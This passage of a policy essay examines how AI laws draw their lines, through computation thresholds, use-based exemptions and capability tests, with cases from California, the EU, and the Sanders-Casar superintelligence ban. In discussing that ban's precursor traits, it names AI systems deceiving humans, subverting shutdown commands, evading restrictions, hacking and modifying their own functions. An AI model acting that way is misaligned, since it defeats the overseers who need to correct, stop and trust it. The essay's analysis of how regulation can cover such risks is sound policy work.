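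Updates raise a similar question. The Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* lists "material modification" among the terms the draft would define. If a lab had to repeat its tests only after a material modification, it would have reason to release many small updates instead of one large one. Twenty successive updates, each improving a model's performance by 4 percent, would together more than double it. Medical devices drifted in this way under the 510(k) route, through chains in which each device was similar to the one before it.

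A fixed threshold can also cover more models every year. As chips get cheaper, more developers can afford to train a model with 10²⁵ operations, so the number of regulated models rises even as the best exempt model improves. An official who counted only the regulated models would conclude that the rule was getting stricter.

Gupta and Reddie add the political objection that thresholds are easy to renegotiate when nobody has defined the harm they are meant to prevent. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a framework that restricted exports of advanced chips and trained models, using limits based largely on computation. Within four months, under a new president, it announced it would withdraw the framework, citing the burden on industry and damage to diplomacy. In December 2025 the administration let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers in return for a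 share of the revenue. Gupta and Reddie think a definition based on harmful effects would have made officials respond to evidence about misuse. That seems optimistic, since an administration that wanted to sell chips could have disputed the evidence.

Their other objection is that small systems can be dangerous. Ukraine's army uses models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, on hardware roughly 14 times less powerful than an H200, and a Chinese-made dataset helps models find radar and missile parts on American destroyers. These examples are strong evidence against using computation as the test for weapons, but weaker evidence against using it in a law on superintelligence, because a model that recognises ships is not on the way to general intelligence.

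Legislators can make a threshold harder to move. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 Senate bill, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, and according to Congress Docket, officials could change it only by a rule that Congress approved. This would stop an agency from quietly raising the threshold, but also from quickly lowering it if better methods made smaller models dangerous. The exemption could then widen to cover dangerous models while Congress did nothing.

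### California's second threshold

California first tried a strict law with a computation threshold, SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million to train. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

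Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), the group called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary". It advised lawmakers to state a policy's goal before choosing a number, and to provide for replacing the measure as well as updating the number. The group took no position on any bill. In September 2025, Newsom signed a new bill, SB 53, which Anthropic supported.

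| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training costs | Over 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning |
| Size of company | No revenue threshold | Heaviest duties only above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Main duties | Take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, be able to shut models down, hire outside auditors every year | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers |
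| Who can move the line | A state agency, from 2027 | The legislature, on yearly advice from a state department |

SB 1047 and SB 53 use the same computation threshold. SB 53 is lighter because lawmakers removed duties and exempted smaller companies from the heaviest remaining ones. It also does not address the main objection in the veto of SB 1047, since it exempts small, specialised models just as SB 1047 would have.

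This history is consistent with both lobbying and honest revision. Bommasani and colleagues recommended more openness, protection for whistleblowers and outside evaluation. The law included the first two but did not require outside evaluation, which labs would probably have found the most expensive. But the change has not all gone one way. In September 2026 Newsom ordered officials to speed up work on a state law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). The $500 million threshold will also exempt fewer developers each year as the industry grows, unless somebody raises it.

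### Intended use

A line drawn by intended use regulates AI according to the job it does. The EU AI Act puts many of its duties on systems for listed "high-risk" purposes, such as choosing job applicants or judging who can borrow money. The same model can be exempt from these duties as a writing assistant and regulated as a recruitment tool. The intended purpose is the one the provider states in its instructions, advertising and technical documents, so a company can stay outside the line by selling its product as general help with paperwork. If an employer then uses it to rank applicants, the duties can pass to the employer, who may not know they exist, and the rejected applicants are unlikely to find out.

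The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act covered almost every system built for a listed purpose. Parliament and the member states later added an exception for systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they perform a narrow procedural task or prepare material for a human decision. The provider judges whether its own system qualifies, much as American food companies judge their own ingredients. Unlike the food companies, it has to record its reasons and enter the system in an EU database.

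A series of small changes could greatly widen what this exception covers. Suppose a recruitment tool sorts 2,000 applications by date. The second version also sets aside incomplete applications, the third groups the rest by years of experience, and the fourth puts the most promising group on top. Each step looks like preparation for a human decision, but a recruiter who reads only the first 50 applications has let the tool reject everyone else. The fourth version should probably count as profiling people, which rules out the exception, but the provider makes that judgement first.

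### Europe's delay

The Act's high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, the chip equipment maker ASML and the AI developer Mistral, signed an open letter asking for a two-year pause. A Commission spokesman promptly ruled one out, but in November the Commission proposed a delay in a package called the Digital Omnibus. It said the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were not ready.

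In May 2026 negotiators for Parliament and the member states agreed on new start dates for the duties, 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The agreement also extended some of the relief for small companies, which have fewer than 250 employees, to companies with up to 750.

The Act covers high-risk systems put on the market before the start date only if their design later changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by 2030. Delaying the start date by 16 months therefore adds 16 months of products that the law may never cover, and gives companies a reason to launch early and change little.

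The Commission had also wanted to drop the database entry for systems that claim the exception, which would have left outsiders with no list of them. More than 120 civil society groups and trade unions had opposed the package, and the negotiators kept the entry. The opponents lost on the delay, which made headlines, but won on an obscure clause that few voters could have heard of. Public choice theorists would expect the opposite unless the opponents had staff who read the text, as these groups did. The delay doesn't settle whether the Commission was responding to lobbying or correcting a problem with the rules, because the companies' letter and the missing standards both gave it a reason to act.

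### Capability

Capability comes closest to what people fear, but a model's measured capability depends on how it is tested. ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test that puts the player in unfamiliar environments, all of which people can solve. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) quotes November 2026 results from ARC Prize, which organises the test. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard version and 100 percent with a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models. If a law regulated every model that scored 80 percent or more, Astra would be exempt under the standard version and regulated under the adapted one. A company that advertises the higher score would have reason to give the regulator the lower one, and could truthfully say that it used the standard version.

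A legal threshold can also be based on human performance, in which case the law has to specify which people AI is compared with. Suppose a system beats the average adult at 70 of 100 tasks and beats specialists at 30. A ban on systems that exceed human performance at most tasks would cover this system if the comparison were with the average adult, but not if it were with specialists. An official could choose the comparison group in one sentence of guidance, much as NHTSA let millions of family vehicles count as light trucks by deciding what "primarily" meant.

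A lab's own employees could check the choice of test and the result, as could any evaluators with access to the model before its release, but few others could. Some employees are willing to disagree with their companies in public. Fortune reports that several at leading labs, including researchers and engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, signed statements supporting the Sanders and Casar ban.

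### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The Sanders and Casar bill (S. 5493 in the Senate) combines capability lines with a computation threshold and sorts AI into four groups. The table draws on *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) and Reason's account of the bill's text.

| Group | What puts a system in it | What the bill would do |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | It exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity | Ban it permanently |
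| Systems with a "precursor" trait | It shows any one of six traits that "could lead to" superintelligence | Forbid anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy it |
| Advanced AI | It took 10²⁵ or more operations to train | Pause development, then require a federal charter |
| Everything else | None of the above | Leave it legal |

The definition seems to have changed before the bill was introduced. The summary that Sanders and Casar published in early September covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of tasks. Press accounts of the bill they introduced on 23 September describe systems that exceed human performance, and Stan gives the range as "most" domains or tasks. A summary can be looser than a legal text, so the sponsors may not have changed their minds. But the difference could decide whether a real product is legal, because a system that only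 equals human performance would meet the first definition and not the second. On the day the sponsors announced the ban, OpenAI released its Astra model, and its president said that it might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that equals human reasoning, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

The summary also covered any system that "can easily be modified" to reach that level, a phrase that press accounts of the introduced bill leave out. With the phrase, a lab could not make a dangerous model legal just by removing its tools or internet access, because a customer could restore them. The phrase would also widen the ban over time. Suppose that upgrading a certain model to superintelligence costs $100 million today and $100,000 in five years. A regulator might not call the upgrade easy now but would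 have to by then, so the ban would come to cover a model that had not changed. This would narrow the exemption, whereas most exemptions in the earlier cases widened. A lab with much to lose would therefore press for a definition of "easily", perhaps as a sum of money, and a fixed sum would soon need defending too.

Five of the six precursor traits appear in press accounts. Reason lists the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call adds the ability to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, also gives subverting shutdown commands as an example of a dangerous ability the ban would cover.

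Each trait leaves room for boundary lobbying. A chatbot that bluffs in a card game deceives a human. A program that saves notes to use in later conversations arguably modifies its own functions. A regulator would sensibly exempt both, and would then have to decide whether to exempt a sales assistant that exaggerates and an agent that rewrites its own instructions. The regulator would also have to decide whether a model trained to refuse hacking requests still has the capacity to hack. Labs would say that it does not display the trait, but a strict official would say that it does, because people can often remove such training from a model they have downloaded.

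The sponsors' summary lists no exemptions for uses such as medicine or defence. The bill gives developers no special permission, so they have to stay outside its definitions. Casar told reporters he was excited about "medical breakthroughs" from AI, but a judge could disregard that remark.

Unlike the Senate bill of 2025, the Sanders and Casar ban covers internal deployment. The Senate bill defines deploying a system as giving someone access to it outside the developer's custody, according to AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). Under that definition, a lab that used its strongest model only for its own research would not be deploying it.

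### Demand on the first day

Schlangen argues in Reason that the bill would outlaw models already in use, and he bases this on the sponsors' own words. They said in the press release introducing the bill that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers, and both abilities are on the list of traits. He also cites an estimate by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Lawyers could argue over whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but Schlangen points out that no such adverb qualifies "automate".

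A defender of the bill can reasonably reply that this is the purpose of a precursor list. A law that waited until a system was clearly superintelligent would come too late to stop it, so the line has to be drawn earlier and may well cover models that already exist. But this doesn't change what companies would do next.

A ban that covers products already in use creates immediate demand for exemptions. A narrow ban on future systems threatens profits that a few labs have yet to make, but a ban on current models takes working products away from hospitals, banks and software companies. Because it covers possession and funding as well as development, it also threatens investors and anyone who has downloaded a model with one of the traits. Violators risk up to 20 years in prison, and the penalties apply to reckless violations as well as deliberate ones, so even employees with no stake in the firm's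 profits would want a written exemption.

Suppose the ban covers 50 products, two of them dangerous, and the new department can examine one a week. Clearing the 48 harmless products separately would take most of a year. Their owners and customers would reasonably ask for something quicker, such as an exemption for "tools that assist professionals", and most legislators would agree that the ban was never meant for harmless products. If the two dangerous products also assist professionals, the exemption would cover them too, and their makers could rely on customers of the harmless products, such as hospitals, to lobby for it.

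Exempting the 48 harmless products would correct the rule rather than show regulatory capture. Exemptions of this kind should grow more slowly as the harmless cases run out, but AI companies launch and update products so often that the harmless cases may never run out. The first large exemption would also set the precedent for every later request, and the department would be granting it with no experience and very few staff.

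The pause on advanced AI works differently because the delay hurts the firms. Development may resume only once the department is fully staffed and has set clear rules. The labs would want the department to open quickly and set simple rules, and they might support its budget. Opponents of AI could prolong the pause by blocking that budget. Either side could dispute what "fully staffed" means.

The bill has little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress, Fortune notes. Narrower bans may do better. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill that would forbid self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist. Reason reports that Casar wants a "skinny bill" on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI, and thinks some Republicans might support it.

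A narrower ban would threaten fewer products and so create less demand for exemptions. It would also depend more on a single definition. The Sanders and Casar bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and doesn't define it. Suppose a lab's AI proposes, runs and analyses 1,000 experiments a day while one researcher presses a button to approve each batch. The lab could say that a human is improving the model with AI assistance. If officials accepted that, the researcher could later approve batches twice as large, or review only a sample of them.

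### A ban or a high bar

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who has long called for a federal AI agency, opposes the bill. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), he objected to one country permanently banning all research into superhuman AI, which he thought would guarantee that the US fell behind. He also called the proposal "naive about the complexities in benchmarking" and feared it would let authoritarians "play games with the rules".

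Marcus preferred wording by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced technology. Aguirre would let developers carry on with "narrowly-scoped AI tools" and with systems they reasonably expect to be "significantly below the current frontier" in software development, cyber and autonomous abilities. They could build anything more capable only after showing a competent, independent authority, with high assurance, that people could control it. Marcus liked this because it gives companies a standard to meet, whereas only an act of Congress could undo a permanent ban.

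Aguirre's version would have an official make the decision instead of Congress. Case-by-case decisions have usually favoured applicants, but here the lab would bear the burden of proof, so missing data would count against it. An agency can weaken such a burden, as EPA did with refineries when it lacked price data and accepted an assumption that favoured the applicants.

The phrase "current frontier" is ambiguous. If it means the frontier on the day the law passes, the exempt class has a fixed capability ceiling. If it means the frontier at any given time, the ceiling rises whenever the authority approves a stronger model. Suppose "significantly below" means half as capable, and the authority approves one model a year that is 30 percent better than the last. After three approvals, a developer could build a model about 10 percent better than the original frontier without needing permission.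 Narrow tools have no ceiling under either reading, so even the most powerful protein designer would remain legal if it did nothing else.

### What a treaty would leave legal

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence, published a draft treaty in November 2025 called *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The treaty sorts AI development mainly by computation. States would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations, monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller ones alone. The 10²⁴ limit is a tenth of the threshold for the Sanders and Casar pause and a hundredth of California's.

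The draft would also restrict research into more efficient training methods. By the formula for training computation, a threshold loses its effect faster as *g* rises, and would keep its effect indefinitely if *g* were 1. Slowing this research is the only way to keep a threshold effective without repeatedly lowering it. But the restriction is hard to enforce, because a better method can fit in a short paper, while a cluster of chips needs a building and a power supply.

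Like most strict regimes, the treaty would need exceptions, and a version of the draft would let its administrators permit activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. Those exceptions depend on intended use, so they would bring the problems of use-based exemptions into a treaty whose limits are based on computation. One useful difference from exemptions in national law is that the losers would be a few well-informed governments instead of a scattered public. If one country won a generous reading of "medical technology", its rivals would fear that it was gaining ground and could use their intelligence agencies to find out. They might object, or they might ask for the same exception.

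### Drift without amendment

A legal category can come to cover far more capable systems without any change in its wording. Frontier models scored below 1 percent on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark when it appeared in March 2026, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). By November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79 percent on the standard version, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

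The scores probably overstate how much the models improved in general. The test's designers chose problems that were easy for people and hard for the models of the day, so scores were bound to start low, and a model can score near zero while being close to solving many problems. Still, a lawmaker who looked at the March results could have concluded that general models were too weak at unfamiliar tasks to need regulating. If California's yearly review of its definitions had taken place in February, it could have missed the whole change.

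Whether an exemption narrows as models improve depends on how the law defines it. Suppose that in March three countries each adopted a rule that exempted every existing model. The first regulates models that score over 50 percent on a capability test, the second regulates models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, and the third regulates AI sold for medical diagnosis. By November the best models score over 50 percent, so the first country regulates them without a new vote or decision. The second regulates them only if the improvement came from more computation, and the third only if someone sells them to diagnose patients. Capability is the hardest of the three to measure, but only a capability rule covers more models simply because they have improved.

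Firms could respond by pressing for a harder test. They would have a good argument, because a test that every new model passes no longer distinguishes between models. But if the regulator switched to a harder test and kept the cut-off at 50 percent, the same models would be exempt again.

The boundaries of categories based on use can shift when general models take over specialised work. New proteins were mostly designed with specialised biology models, which look like obvious narrow tools. In November 2026 OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models could design proteins by reasoning and writing code. Laboratory tests found signs of binding for all five targets, and UA.News put the share of successful designs at about 11 percent. Specialised models still helped supply sequences and choose candidates.

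A law exempting "protein design tools" would once have covered a group of specialised programs. Now a company could put a general model behind a filter that accepts only requests about proteins and claim the same exemption. The company might be honest about the product's purpose, but the exemption would cover a model that can also write software and plan experiments, limited only by the filter. A regulator could require the underlying model to be narrow too, but hospitals and drug companies that used the product would then have reason to object.

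Tools that are each exempt can also be powerful in combination. Suppose a protein designer, a program that searches the scientific literature and a program that runs laboratory robots each count as narrow, and a modest general model falls below every threshold. A customer who connects the four has a system that can design a protein, run the experiment and improve the design from the results. If the law regulates only what developers build, the combined system is unregulated, and the customer, the only one who knows what it can do, may have no duty to report it.
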